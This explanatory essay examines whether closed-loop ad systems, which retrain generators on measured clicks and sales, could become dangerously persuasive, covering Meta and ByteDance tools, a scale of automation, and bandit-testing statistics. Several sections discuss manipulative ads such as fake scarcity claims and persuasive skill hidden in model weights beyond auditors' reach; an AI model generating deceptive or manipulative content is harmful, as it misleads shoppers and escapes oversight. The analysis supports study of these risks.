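# Can ad systems that learn from real purchases become dangerously persuasive?

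## What closed-loop ad optimization is and what has to be judged

Closed-loop ad optimization uses people's measured responses to earlier ads to change the ads that an AI model writes next. The model writes several versions of an ad, a platform such as Facebook or TikTok shows them to people, and software counts the clicks and purchases and feeds the counts back into the model. Advertisers compared versions of their ads long before this was possible, but people wrote the versions and interpreted the results. When software does both, the process can run far more often, and without anybody understanding why one ad beat another. Whether the system could also become dangerously persuasive depends on several separate facts about how it works.

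### One lamp, four steps

Suppose a small company sells a clip-on reading lamp for $30. It starts the loop by uploading a photo, the price and a few facts about the lamp.

1. Generation. A model writes twelve ads for the lamp. Each is a variant, meaning one version of an ad that competes with other versions for the same product. One variant mentions the warm light, another the partner asleep on the other side of the bed.
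2. Delivery. The delivery system, which is the platform's software for deciding which person sees which ad, shows the variants. One showing of one ad to one person is an impression.
3. Measurement. The platform records who clicks and who goes on to buy. A purchase of the lamp is a conversion, the term for whatever action the advertiser pays for. For other advertisers it may be a sign-up or an app install.
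4. Update. The results change what the model writes next. If the sleeping partner sold lamps, the next twelve variants will have more sleeping partners in them.

The delivery step isn't entirely neutral, because the delivery system too is learning, at the same time and from the same clicks and purchases. Instagram's help page about ads describes an auction that picks the ad with the highest score. The score combines the advertiser's bid, a rating of the ad's quality and an estimate of how likely this particular person is to do what the advertiser wants. The estimates improve as more people click and buy.

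Two ratios summarize the measurements. Click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions, as in Google's *Clickthrough rate (CTR)*. Conversion rate (CVR) is conversions divided by clicks, though Google's *Conversion rate* defines the denominator slightly more broadly, as all the ad interactions that Google can trace to a conversion. Suppose two of the lamp variants get 10,000 impressions each. The first draws 100 clicks and 5 purchases, and the second draws 200 clicks and 4 purchases. Their CTRs are 1% and 2%, and their CVRs are 5% and 2%. A loop that learns from clicks will write more ads like the second. A loop that learns from purchases will lean toward the first, but on weak evidence, because chance alone easily produces a difference between 5 purchases and 4. If the observed rates were the true ones, a standard test would need about 2,300 impressions of each variant to detect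 the difference in clicks 80% of the time, and about 700,000 to detect the difference in purchases as reliably.

Platforms of every size have this problem. Meta (2025), which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes billions of daily interactions between users and ads, among which clicks and conversions are "very sparse". Marketers can now produce practically endless ad variants, according to *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), but live traffic is noisy and so limited that they can test only a few.

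Engineers use "closed loop" in more than one sense. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes a closed-loop system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, that serves over 400 million users and learns continuously from their feedback. It learns which existing ads to show to whom, but does not rewrite them. In *NextAds*, a proposal for personalized video advertising, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that most such systems pick the best of a small pool of finished videos. The makers of those videos can use viewers' reactions only in the next round of production, whereas a generative system could revise an ad between impressions. Persuasive ability depends on the ads' content, so here a loop counts as closed only if measured responses to generated ads change which ads the model generates next.

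ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has built a closed-loop ad system, described in *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026). The system attaches twelve generated videos to a product and shows them at random in a reserved pool of traffic, so that the ordinary ranking software cannot favor any of them. A video counts only after at least 1,000 impressions. The videos with the best and worst results, measured mainly by click-through rate (CTR), become a training pair for a reward model, which predicts which of two ads will do better. The reward model then helps train the video generator. The team also trains a second model to catch clickbait and visual defects, since videos with either can still get many clicks. Meta has done something similar with text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a language model tuned on the real performance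 of ads as well as the preferences of human raters.

### Which sales the ad caused

Some people who buy a product after seeing an ad would have bought it anyway. An incremental conversion is a purchase that would not have happened without the ad. Nobody can identify one by looking at a single customer, so counting them takes a randomized experiment. People are assigned to groups at random, so any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the treatment. Google's *Set up Conversion Lift measurement* describes an experiment in which one group sees the advertiser's ads and the control group sees whatever ad came next in the auction. If each group has a million people, and 600 in the first group and 450 in the control group buy a lamp, the ads caused about 150 sales. According to Google's *About Conversion Lift*, not every account can run such a test.

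The other standard comparison, the A/B test, compares variants of an ad, with no group that goes without one. The platform assigns people to variant A or B at random, but the delivery system still chooses who in each group sees the ad, and it may choose different sorts of people for A than for B. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), most of them Meta employees, call this divergent delivery in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. They defend it as intentional, since advertisers want to know how a campaign will do in ordinary use, which includes the delivery system's choices. But it also makes it harder to tell whether A's wording is more persuasive than B's.

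### Three customers

Ana has never thought about reading lamps. An ad shows her that a clip-on lamp can light a page without lighting the room, and she buys one. This is persuasion because the message changed what she did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence beliefs, attitudes or intentions through communication. "Deliberate" doesn't describe a closed-loop ad system well, since the software may only be optimizing a number. It seems better to drop the requirement of intent, as *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) does.

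Ben buys the lamp because the ad says that three are left and that the price goes up in ten minutes, but the warehouse is full and the price is not going to change. This is manipulation, influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it slightly differently, as changing people's beliefs or behavior without their full awareness or consent. The two definitions mostly agree. They could differ on an ad that exploits a shopper's compulsion without hiding anything, if the shopper knows exactly what the ad is doing and buys anyway.

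Suppose Chloe puts a lamp in her online basket one night, planning to pay for it the next evening. The ad delivery system estimates that she is likely to buy it and shows her an ad for the lamp at five o'clock that day. She clicks on the ad and pays. The sale counts as a conversion, though the ad changed at most when she bought the lamp. This is audience selection, which raises measured conversions by showing ads to people who were already likely to convert.

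The platform records one impression, one click and one conversion for each of Ana, Ben and Chloe. A lift test would remove Chloe from the total, because people like her also buy in the control group, without seeing the ad. It would not distinguish Ana from Ben, because that requires someone to read the ad and know what is in the warehouse.

### The worry at its strongest

Platforms observe how a great many people spend their own money. Burtch and colleagues drew on 181,890 A/B tests that advertisers ran on Meta's platforms over less than three months of 2025, with about 27 billion observations, each of one user in one test. In academic research, Hölbling and colleagues used strict criteria to search for experiments comparing the persuasiveness of language models with that of people, and found seven studies with 17,422 participants in total. Those studies supplied twelve comparisons, with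 between 300 and 4,511 participants each. Ten measured attitudes, for instance by asking people to rate how far they agreed with a policy. One measured what people intended to do, and one measured what they did.

This pattern is usual but not universal. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, write that existing work "overwhelmingly measures people's attitudes, not their behaviour". Their own experiments, with 14,779 adults in the UK, recorded whether people signed real petitions and gave money to charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also includes an experiment on real donations. But even in Hackenburg and colleagues' work, participants were paid to take part in a conversation with an AI model, and the actions required fairly little of them.

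A closed loop can also find methods of persuasion that no researcher has thought to test, because it keeps whatever sells, even if nobody knows why it works. Suppose that some turn of phrase works very well on one person in a thousand. The largest comparison in Hölbling and colleagues' collection would include only four or five such people, too few to notice, while a platform would reach millions of them and could learn to recognize them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists training on user feedback among the things that could make AI-generated content more persuasive in future. Advertising supplies this feedback constantly, and companies have a financial incentive to use it. Whatever the loop learned would be stored in the weights of a company's model, which outsiders could not inspect and the company's own staff might not know to examine. The company could then use the same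 model to persuade people about things other than the products it had learned to sell.

But comparing billions with thousands overstates the platforms' advantage. The 27 billion observations average about 150,000 per test across 181,890 tests. At the lamp's rate of 5 purchases per 10,000 impressions, that would mean roughly 75 sales per test if each person saw the ad once. Many A/B tests also compare audiences or budgets rather than messages. So all this data makes a generator more persuasive only if lessons from one product carry over to the next, and only if it's possible to tell from the records whether an ad changed minds or just reached the right people. Academic experiments are much smaller, but their designers know who saw which message and why.

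### Six claims to test

The worry is justified only if all of the following claims are true, and each depends on different evidence. If the first four were true but the fifth were false, for example, the system could be very good at selling household products without being dangerously persuasive.

1. The loop is really closed. A platform can sell a tool that writes ads and another that ranks them without connecting the two. Meta writes that it wants to enable "agentic, insight-driven advertiser automation", but an ambition is not a deployment. The evidence to look for is engineering papers and product documents that trace a path from results back to the generator, and figures on how much advertising passes through it.
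2. The loop learns from outcomes. It might learn mostly from noise, or from clicks when the advertiser cares about purchases. What bears on this is the training signal that platforms describe in their papers, together with live randomized comparisons between a generator trained on performance data and the same generator without that training.
3. Good variants are far better than average ones. If every competent ad for the lamp sells about equally well, even an endless search has little to find. The quantity that matters is the spread, the standard deviation of true effects across different messages for the same purpose. Archives of many message tests can supply an estimate, provided that the analyst removes the contribution of chance, because the apparent winner of any test has usually had some luck.
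4. The gain is persuasion. Lift tests bear on this, as do comparisons in which every variant reaches the same kind of audience. Whether the persuasion is also manipulation is a further matter, and conversion figures cannot settle it. It takes people who read the ads and check their claims against the facts.
5. The learned skill transfers beyond ads. A model that has found out that readers worry about waking their partners knows something about lamps. For the danger to be general, it would have to have learned something that also helps to change a vote or to talk an employee out of a password. The direct test is to take a generator trained on ad results, set it to persuade people about something that nobody is selling, and compare it in a randomized experiment with the same model before that training.
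6. Outsiders would not notice. Instagram users can look up an ad in Meta's public Ads Library, and advertisers get reports on their own tests, but Burtch and colleagues note that the public A/B testing interface breaks audiences down only by age and gender. The evidence here is what such libraries and reports disclose, and whether an auditor who had nothing else could detect a generator that had become much more persuasive, or had started to lie.

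## Establishing how far ad creation has been automated

In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, Zuckerberg described a kind of advertising in which a business would tell Meta what result it wanted, connect its bank account and pay for as many of those results as Meta could deliver. The business would not have to provide the ad's text, pictures and video (its "creative"), say whom the ads should reach, or do any measurement of its own "except to be able to read the results that we spit out".

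According to Zuckerberg, Meta first built ways to measure ads' results, so it could organize its business around them and not just impressions. Then it took over most of the targeting. Businesses used to request audiences such as women aged 18 to 24 in a particular place, but Meta now discourages such limits because it believes its software is better at finding customers. Businesses still made the ads, though Zuckerberg thought Meta was "pretty close" to being able to do that too. Advertisers who cared about the details could still supply their own ads.

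Zuckerberg also expected advertising's share of GDP, which the interviewer put at 1% or 2% historically, to grow, perhaps by a lot. He explained only that advertising today mostly means buying a billboard or a commercial. One reason for growth may be that companies budget for ad space because they don't know what it will bring in, but would have no obvious reason to stop buying sales at a price below their profit on each one. This only works if the sales are incremental, unlike Chloe's, and under this plan Meta itself would count them.

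The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Meta aimed to fully automate ad creation by the end of 2026. Under the reported plan, an advertiser would supply a picture of the product and a budget, and Meta's software would do the rest.

### What Meta has released

In October 2023, Meta added its first generative tools to Ads Manager, the software advertisers use to set up campaigns (Fortune, 2023). The two batches of releases most relevant to the plan came in June and October 2026.

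The main item in June was what Meta calls an end-to-end creative solution. It lets an advertiser see in one place which of its ads are doing well, generate new ones based on them, and test those. Meta described this as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). Meta gave the tool to select advertisers first. According to IT Brief UK, it has two parts: Creative Strategy Space, which turns a campaign's results into decisions about new ads while the campaign is still running, and Brand Memory, which learns a company's identity and tone from its past advertising. Hutchinson adds that the tool's guidance covers how people are responding to ads in general on each of Meta's apps. The lamp seller may therefore get advice based on other companies' results.

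In October Meta gave more powers to its business assistant, a chatbot for advertisers. It can now draw on what the advertiser tried last quarter and on the goals the advertiser has described, as Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*, reports. Meta is also enabling it to make ad material, change the targeting and change the budget. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *Meta廣告週秀AI行銷新招 智慧工具包辦廣告製作與購物*, gives the fullest account of what is finished and what isn't:

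| Tool | Status when announced |
|---|---|
| Making video ads from still images | Fully released, October |
| Connecting outside AI tools that build and manage campaigns | Expanded, October |
| Assistant that makes ad material and changes targeting and budget on request | Being added, October |
| End-to-end creative solution | Select advertisers, June |
| Built-in approval workflow for ads | In test, June |
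| Uploading brand guidelines and strategy to the assistant | In test, October |
| Paying for products inside the Meta AI chatbot | In test, October |
| Scheduled performance reports and alerts from the assistant | Planned, October |

Advertisers still have to supply product catalog data, brand assets and other creative materials, according to TechRadar's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, which describes their job as moving from making content to managing it. The video generator starts from uploaded pictures. Marketers then choose among concepts and edit the openings, sound, captions and endings. The assistant acts when an advertiser tells it to.

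It is less clear whether advertisers must also approve each ad. EMARKETER's *Meta's AI push at Cannes Lions highlights social's automation race* lists an approval workflow among the June updates. The workflow would make it easier for a team to sign off on ads, but that doesn't mean sign-off is required. Defaults also matter, because an advertiser enrolled in an AI tool automatically has approved the generated images only in the sense of not having switched them off. PPC Land reports that Meta enrolled REI, an American outdoor retailer, in an AI image tool this way.

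Meta is close to the plan as the Wall Street Journal described it. A lamp seller with one photo and a budget can get a video ad made from the photo and can ask an assistant to handle much of the rest. Meta is further from Zuckerberg's version, because neither the June nor the October releases include a campaign that needs only an objective and a bank account. The larger gap is that the released tools rely on a person to ask for the next batch of ads, which the plan would not require.

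### How much advertising goes through these tools

Meta has published two figures on adoption of its AI ad tools, but neither measures how many ads AI writes. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held in July, executives said that over 9 million small businesses use at least one of its AI creative tools. Meta's generative features in Ads Manager include translation and voiceovers, so a shop that only translates its captions might count the same as one whose ads are written entirely by a model. Meta also said that use of image generation more than doubled in the quarter, but gave no starting figure.

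Advantage+, Meta's set of automated campaign tools, had reached an annual run rate of over $75 billion, meaning that it would bring in that much in a year at the current pace. Marketing Dive gives a run rate of over $60 billion for the third quarter of 2025. Advantage+ grew mostly because Meta's ad business as a whole grew, and its share of ad revenue rose only from about 30% to roughly 32%. The later share is based on Meta's ad revenue of $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $238 billion a year. The earlier share is based on EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), which gives third-quarter ad revenue of $63.06 billion in 2026, up 26%, implying about $50 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

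A campaign can also run on Advantage+ with ads that people made. Meta's example on the July call was Underneat, an Indian clothing brand that used to set up each campaign by hand. It adopted Advantage+ sales campaigns with automated choices of audience, placement and budget. None of those choices involves writing an ad. So although roughly a third of Meta's advertising revenue comes from heavily automated campaigns, the share from generated ads is unknown. The share that matters most for the worry about persuasion, from ads whose generator learned from earlier results, is also unknown.

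### A scale of closure

It helps to sort products by how far the results of an ad travel back toward whatever wrote it. There are four levels.

1. People write and software selects. The lamp seller writes twelve headlines, and the platform shows the better ones more often. Results change which headlines people see, but no headline changes.
2. A model writes, people approve and software selects. The seller asks for twelve headlines, deletes the three that are silly and runs the rest. The model that wrote them is the same afterward as before.
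3. Past results train the writer. Before it ever sees the lamp, the model has learned from the measured performance of many other ads. The seller may still approve what it writes.
4. New results retrain the writer, and no person approves. Tuesday's lamp sales change the model that writes Wednesday's ads, and those go straight to shoppers.

Going by Meta's description, its video generator is at level 2. Meta's ad-text model, which was tuned on real performance, and ByteDance's AgenticGen are both at level 3. Neither of Meta's 2026 batches includes anything at level 4.

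The end-to-end creative solution is harder to place, but seems to belong between levels 2 and 3. Ad results affect what it writes next. PPC Land says the same of Meta's enhanced text generation, which uses past ad performance to suggest different messages. Results can affect what a model writes either through training, which changes the model's weights, or by being included in the prompt of an unchanged model. Meta has not said that it trains the new tool on results, and everything it has said is compatible with the second method.

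Placing results in a request and using them in training both count as a closed loop, provided that the results come from generated ads, but they carry quite different risks. Results placed in a request help one advertiser, and somebody could in principle read them to see what information the model had. Training on results changes the model for everybody who uses it, and nobody can read off what it has learned. An ability to persuade that builds up over years and across products would most likely come from training. At Level 3, a model that a company trains once on old results and then leaves alone has learned from people's responses but isn't in a loop. The loop is closed only if the company trains the model again on how the model's own ads did.

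The scale also combines learning and human approval, which can vary separately. In Google's responsive search ads, advertisers write up to 15 headlines and 4 descriptions, and Google's software tries out combinations and favors those that do well, which is level 1. Google also offers to write additional text based on the advertiser's website and existing ads. Once an advertiser turns this on, the text can run without anybody approving each line. This is more automated than level 2, but the software writing the text doesn't necessarily learn from the results, so the feedback loop is no more closed.

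Amazon and TikTok sell tools at about level 2. In September 2025, Amazon introduced an agent that plans and produces ads in conversation with the advertiser. TikTok's Symphony tools turn product pictures or a web page into videos the advertiser can use. ByteDance's research is more advanced than the public descriptions of Symphony suggest, so a platform's marketing alone is not a reliable guide to its level.

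Ads inside chatbots began lower on the scale. When OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, it put them below the answers, labeled them, and said they would not influence the answers. In that design, the chatbot shows ads but its model doesn't write them.

Meta's Business Agent talks to a company's customers on WhatsApp and Messenger, recommends products and completes sales. By July 2026, more than a million businesses were using it each week. Larger businesses can set rules in advance, but no person could approve each message, because the agent writes it while the customer waits. Zuckerberg said on the July call that such an agent "learns over time", though his example was passing insights back to the business, not retraining on sales. He also expects more of these products to charge businesses only when they get results, as Meta's ads do. That would give Meta a direct financial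 reason to train the agent on which conversations end in a purchase. If a company does reach level 4, it may well do so in conversations like these before it does in ordinary ads, because no person approves each message.

Advertisers might also automate ad creation with outside tools. In October Meta expanded its Ads MCP server, which lets other companies' AI tools build and manage campaigns on Meta through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. An advertiser could presumably have its own AI agent read the results each morning, write new ads and publish them, with no person involved after the first day. This would be a closed loop, but it would fall short of level 4 because the agent's weights would stay the same. Meta's announcements about its own tools would not show how many advertisers had set up such a loop.

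### How to read an announcement

Companies describe products at all four levels with the same few words, especially "learns", "optimizes" and "AI-powered". The levels differ in what changes when results come in. If only the budget, the audience or the mix of ads shown changes, the product is at level 1 or 2, however sophisticated the software. Zuckerberg and Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, spent a good part of the July call discussing large language models that predict which ad suits which person. These models read and rank ads, but a hurried reader could easily mistake them for models that write ads.

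If the text or pictures change, the next question is what the generator learned from. Brand Memory learns from a company's past ads, which teaches it to sound like the company, but it could do that without data on whether the ads worked. "Based on performance" is a stronger claim, but it could mean either that the generator was trained on sales data or that a sales report was included in the prompt. Evidence of level 3 would be a statement that the company trained or fine-tuned the generator on clicks or purchases, preferably with the date and the data used. This kind of detail appears in engineering papers but mostly not in press releases. Evidence of level 4 would also include a retraining schedule and an account of what happens between the model producing an ad and the ad first being shown.

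An ad system's settings are the easiest way to tell whether a person approves the ads it generates. An announcement that advertisers "can review" the ads doesn't specify what happens if they don't. A person is approving the ads if the system holds them until they are reviewed, but if they run without review, a busy shop owner with forty products isn't approving them.

The wording of each announcement also matters, because companies announce products at different stages. Of the items in the table above, only the video generator was described as fully released, and several were in test or planned. Meta said in July that its new image model, Muse Image, could "improve its own work" and produce better ad variations from what an advertiser gives it. That description doesn't establish level 4, because a model can revise a picture several times before anyone sees it, based on its own assessment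 of what looks good and without any response from shoppers.

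## Choosing among ad variants with bandit tests

A seller with many versions of an ad has to find out which ones work. In dynamic creative optimization, software combines headlines, images and calls to action (such as a "Shop Now" button), shows people the combinations, and then favors the ones that do well. Facebook's *Dynamic Creative* (2017) introduced the company's version as a replacement for building every permutation by hand or generating thousands with custom software.

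Meta's *Ad Creatives* lists the current limits as ten images, ten videos, and five each of titles, body texts, descriptions and calls to action. With one image or video and one of each kind of text per ad, an advertiser could make 20 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 12,500, different ads for one lamp. According to Meta's *Dynamic Creative*, the software looks for the best combination for each impression, and advertisers can set it to optimize for purchases. People (level 1 of the scale of closure) or a model (level 2) may create the parts, but the problem of choosing among them is the same.

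### Fixed tests and bandit tests

A traditional A/B test splits traffic equally among the variants for a set period, then shows only the winner. With enough traffic this gives an unbiased answer, as Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) note in *LOLA*, but weak variants keep their full share until the test ends. Someone also has to choose the test's length, though nobody can know the best length in advance, as Schwartz, Bradlow and Fader (2017) point out in *Customer Acquisition via Display Advertising Using Multi-Armed Bandit Experiments*.

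A bandit test moves traffic toward better-performing variants while the test is still running. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", a nickname for slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide coins between the machine that has paid best so far and the others, which might be better. In an ad test, each variant is a machine and each impression is a coin.

An ad system that always shows the variant currently ahead can get stuck on a worse one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three slot machines that pay out 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Suppose a gambler assumes 50% for each at the start and always plays the machine with the highest estimate. If the worst machine pays on its first two tries, its average will settle near 70%, still above the 50% assumed for the other two, so the gambler never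 tries them.

### Thompson sampling with three lamp ads

Thompson sampling avoids this problem by choosing partly at random, and more randomly when it has less data. It dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials. Meta used it in the live tests described in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*. Thompson sampling has four steps.

1. Prior. The software starts with a probability distribution over the possible click-through rates (CTRs) of each variant. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which has a mean of α/(α+β) and gets narrower as α+β grows. Beta(1, 1) treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.
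2. Update. After each impression, the software adds 1 to that variant's α if the person clicked and 1 to its β if not. A yes-or-no outcome of this kind is a Bernoulli variable, so statisticians call this the Beta-Bernoulli model.
3. Draw. For the next impression, the software draws one random number from each variant's distribution.
4. Allocation. It shows the variant with the highest draw, and goes back to step 2.

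Suppose the lamp seller has tested two ads on 1,000 impressions each and has just added a third, about reading in hotel rooms.

| Variant | Impressions | Clicks | Distribution | Mean | Chance of being the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm light | 1,000 | 20 | Beta(21, 981) | 2.1% | 4% |
| Sleeping partner | 1,000 | 30 | Beta(31, 971) | 3.1% | 56% |
| Hotel room | 100 | 2 | Beta(3, 99) | 2.9% | 40% |

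The warm-light and hotel ads have the same observed CTR of 2%, but the hotel ad is ten times as likely to be the best of the three. Most of the difference is due to uncertainty. After 1,000 impressions, the warm-light ad's true rate is probably below 3%, but after only 100, the hotel ad's true rate still has about an 11% chance of being above 5%. Some of the difference is due to the prior, which is far too optimistic for an ad, and 100 impressions are not enough to outweigh it.

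If the next three draws are 2.3%, 2.8% and 4.1%, the software shows the hotel ad. If the viewer scrolls past, Beta(3, 99) becomes Beta(3, 100). Over many impressions, each ad's share of the traffic will match its chance of being the best.

In practice, platforms often update in batches, dividing each new batch of impressions in proportion to those chances. Of the next 1,000 impressions, the three ads would get 40, 560 and 400. If these bring 1, 17 and 8 clicks, the hotel ad's distribution becomes Beta(11, 491), with a mean of 2.2%. Its chance of being the best drops to about an eighth, and the sleeping partner ad's chance rises above 80%.

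Regret measures what the testing cost. It is the number of clicks (or purchases) lost by not showing the best variant every time:

regret = Σ (θ\* − θₜ)

Here θ\* is the true rate of the best variant, θₜ is the true rate of the variant shown at impression t, and the sum runs over all impressions. If the true rates are 2%, 3% and 2%, the batch above loses 440 × 0.01 = 4.4 clicks, and an equal split would have lost 6.7.

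For K variants and T impressions, the expected regret of Thompson sampling is at most a constant times √(KT ln T), according to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026). This bound grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per impression shrinks toward zero as the test goes on. But the bound also grows with K, and a text generator can produce any number of variants.

A bandit test can reduce regret, the reward lost by showing weaker variants during the test, without finding a better winner. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization* includes a simulation based on a real email campaign, with 40 variants and 100,000 impressions. Thompson sampling cut regret by about 65% compared with an equal split, but both methods always ended with a variant that beat the best human-written one.

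### Different ads for different viewers

A contextual bandit chooses a variant based on who will see it. The simplest kind keeps separate counts for each group of people, so students might get the hotel ad and parents the ad with the sleeping partner. In *TextBO*, Kang and Yoganarasimhan (2025) mention a system of this type at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. The system divides users into groups and applies Thompson sampling.

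Dividing the audience also divides the data, and a new ad may have had no impressions at all in some groups. Han, Moparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Creative Pre-Ranking*, describe how the gaming platform Roblox handles this. Each ad belongs to a campaign, each campaign to a game, and each game to an audience segment. An ad with little data borrows from the level above it, using the estimate

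(κμ + y) / (κ + n)

where y is the ad's successes, n its impressions, μ the rate one level up, and κ the number of impressions at which the ad's own record counts as much as the borrowed rate. Suppose the lamp campaign averages 2% and κ is 1,000. A new ad with 5 clicks from 100 impressions then gets an estimate of 25/1,100, or 2.3%, and not 5%.

Roblox uses the method to shortlist ads before a slower model makes the final choice for each user. Han and colleagues tested it by replaying logged traffic. The shortlist raised the predicted rate at which people entered the advertised game by 8.14% compared with passing on one random ad per campaign. A random shortlist of the same size raised it by 2.80% over the same baseline. Both figures are based on another model's predictions, not actual plays, although the method went into production after a live A/B test.

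The campaigns in this replay had an average of about 2.6 ads to choose from, and over half of those with more than one ad had exactly two. On Roblox at least, advertisers are not yet uploading nearly as many variants as generators can produce.

Contextual bandits also produce divergent delivery by design, since each variant goes to a different sort of person.

### Why systems learn from clicks

To compare two variants reliably, each needs roughly

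n ≈ 16p(1−p)/δ²

observations, where p is the average of the two rates and δ is the difference between them. The 16 comes from the usual standards for a test, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Meeting both requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. The squared standard error of the difference is 2p(1−p)/n, and 2 × 2.8² is about 16.

Distinguishing a CTR of 2.0% from one of 2.2% takes 16 × 0.021 × 0.979 / 0.002², or about 82,000 impressions per variant. Distinguishing a purchase rate of 1.0% per click from one of 1.1% takes about 166,000 clicks per variant, which at a CTR of 2% means about 8.3 million impressions. Both tests look for a 10% improvement and need about 1,700 events per variant, but the lamp seller gets 1,700 clicks about a hundred times sooner than 1,700 sales.

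| | Clicks | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Rates to tell apart | 2.0% and 2.2% of impressions | 1.0% and 1.1% of clicks |
| Impressions per variant | 82,000 | 8.3 million |
| Variants that a billion impressions can separate | about 12,000 | about 120 |

A billion impressions would therefore be just about enough to test all 12,500 of Meta's possible combinations on clicks. Software can manage with far fewer by scoring the parts instead of the whole ads. Every impression tests one visual, one title and so on at the same time, so with 20 visuals about 1.6 million impressions would be enough to compare all the parts on clicks. This only works if the effect of each part doesn't depend on the others. It would miss a title that does badly with 19 of the visuals but very well with the twentieth.

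A bandit saves traffic by dropping clearly bad variants early, but it still needs roughly this much data to tell two close competitors apart. A platform with many variants to test is therefore under pressure to learn from clicks, even if its advertisers only care about sales. The wait for sales data adds to the pressure. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization* reports opens and other engagement but not conversions, which it describes as noisier for each variant and slower to arrive.

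Large effects are much easier to find. Detecting a variant that raised purchases per click by half, from 1.0% to 1.5%, would take only about 400,000 impressions, so a billion would be enough to test about 2,500 such variants. If a message were dramatically better at selling, a large platform could detect it from purchases alone, but it has enough data to look for small improvements only in clicks.

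### A bank's banners and Upworthy's headlines

Schwartz and colleagues ran a bandit test on a live campaign for a large US bank. For 62 days in 2012, they tested 12 banner ads (four concepts in three sizes) on many websites. They randomly assigned 80% of impressions to a form of Thompson sampling with roughly weekly updates, and 20% to an equal split. The bandit raised savings account applications per impression by 8%, which they estimated as about 240 extra customers on top of some 3,000.

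They then used the data to simulate other methods. Looking for the best ads across all websites gained only about 3% over an equal split. Treating each website as a separate problem gained 10% with Thompson sampling and about 14% with some simpler rules. So most of the gain seems to have come from matching ads to audiences, not from finding an ad that was better for everybody. But the simulation treated the observed rates as the true ones, and the 3,362 conversions were spread over 532 combinations of ad and website, or about six each. Many of the differences between websites must have been due to luck, and methods could score higher in the simulation by exploiting them.

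The campaign also shows that an ad system can lose customers by learning from clicks. Its 757 million impressions brought 336,621 clicks, a hundred for every conversion. In the simulations, the methods that otherwise did best lost between 8% and 12% of customers when they chose ads by clicks instead of conversions. Across the 532 combinations, click rates and conversion rates had a correlation of only 0.02. Sparse data would pull that correlation toward zero and inflate the loss, so the conflict between clicks and sales is probably smaller than it appears here. Still, these results give little reason to think that clicks are a good substitute for sales.

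Ye and colleagues tested whether a language model could give a bandit test a better starting point. They used 17,681 headline tests that the news site Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015, with 277 million impressions. The best of their main models, a small version of Llama 3 trained on some of the results, picked the winning headline in 46.86% of the tests held back for evaluation, compared with 33% for random guessing. That model dates from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

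Their method, LOLA, treats the model's prediction for each headline as if it came from 1,000 earlier impressions. The prediction dominates at first, and real clicks gradually outweigh it. Instead of Thompson sampling, LOLA uses the upper confidence bound rule, which shows the headline with the highest optimistic estimate, meaning its observed CTR plus a margin that shrinks as data comes in. On this archive, the rule did better than Thompson sampling, which explored too much. The table gives LOLA's extra clicks over three alternatives.

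| Impressions per headline | Over an A/B test | Over a plain bandit | Over the language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.69% | 6.95% | 0.09% |
| 200 | 8.16% | 4.98% | 1.78% |
| 1,000 | 5.08% | 2.23% | 5.02% |

With little traffic, nearly all of the gain came from the model's predictions, and the experiment contributed more as traffic grew. The plain bandit had only a small advantage over the A/B test, 2.79% at 1,000 impressions per headline and indistinguishable from chance at 50. All of these figures come from simulations in which Ye and colleagues generated clicks from each headline's average CTR in the archive. *Creative4U* (2025) also found that prediction could help. In its live test, ad images chosen by a model that judges ads had a 2.4% higher CTR and a 0.96% higher conversion rate (CVR) than those chosen by a bandit.

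Better selection among ads that people had written improved results by between 2% and 14% in the bank's campaign and the Upworthy simulations. That gain is valuable to an advertiser, but it isn't an alarming level of persuasion.

### Where bandit tests go wrong

People sometimes buy days after seeing an ad. Suppose an ad with a countdown clock sells 8 lamps per 10,000 impressions, all on the same day, and a calmer ad sells 12, half of them a week later. For the first week, the software records 8 sales for the countdown ad and 6 for the calmer one, because it counts people who will buy later as people who didn't buy. It then shows the countdown ad more often. The later sales can correct this, but only if the campaign is still running and the platform still connects them to the ad. So a bandit that updates quickly will tend to favor ads that hurry people, even when those ads sell less.

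Tastes also change, but the standard version of Thompson sampling assumes that each variant's true rate is fixed. Schwartz and colleagues thought this assumption reasonable for their two months of bank ads. But news headlines go stale in a day or two, and people tire of ads they see often. If the sleeping-partner ad's true CTR fell from 3% to 1%, its estimated CTR after another 1,000 impressions would still be about 2%, the same as the warm-light ad's. Software can give old results less weight to react faster, but then it has less data to work with.

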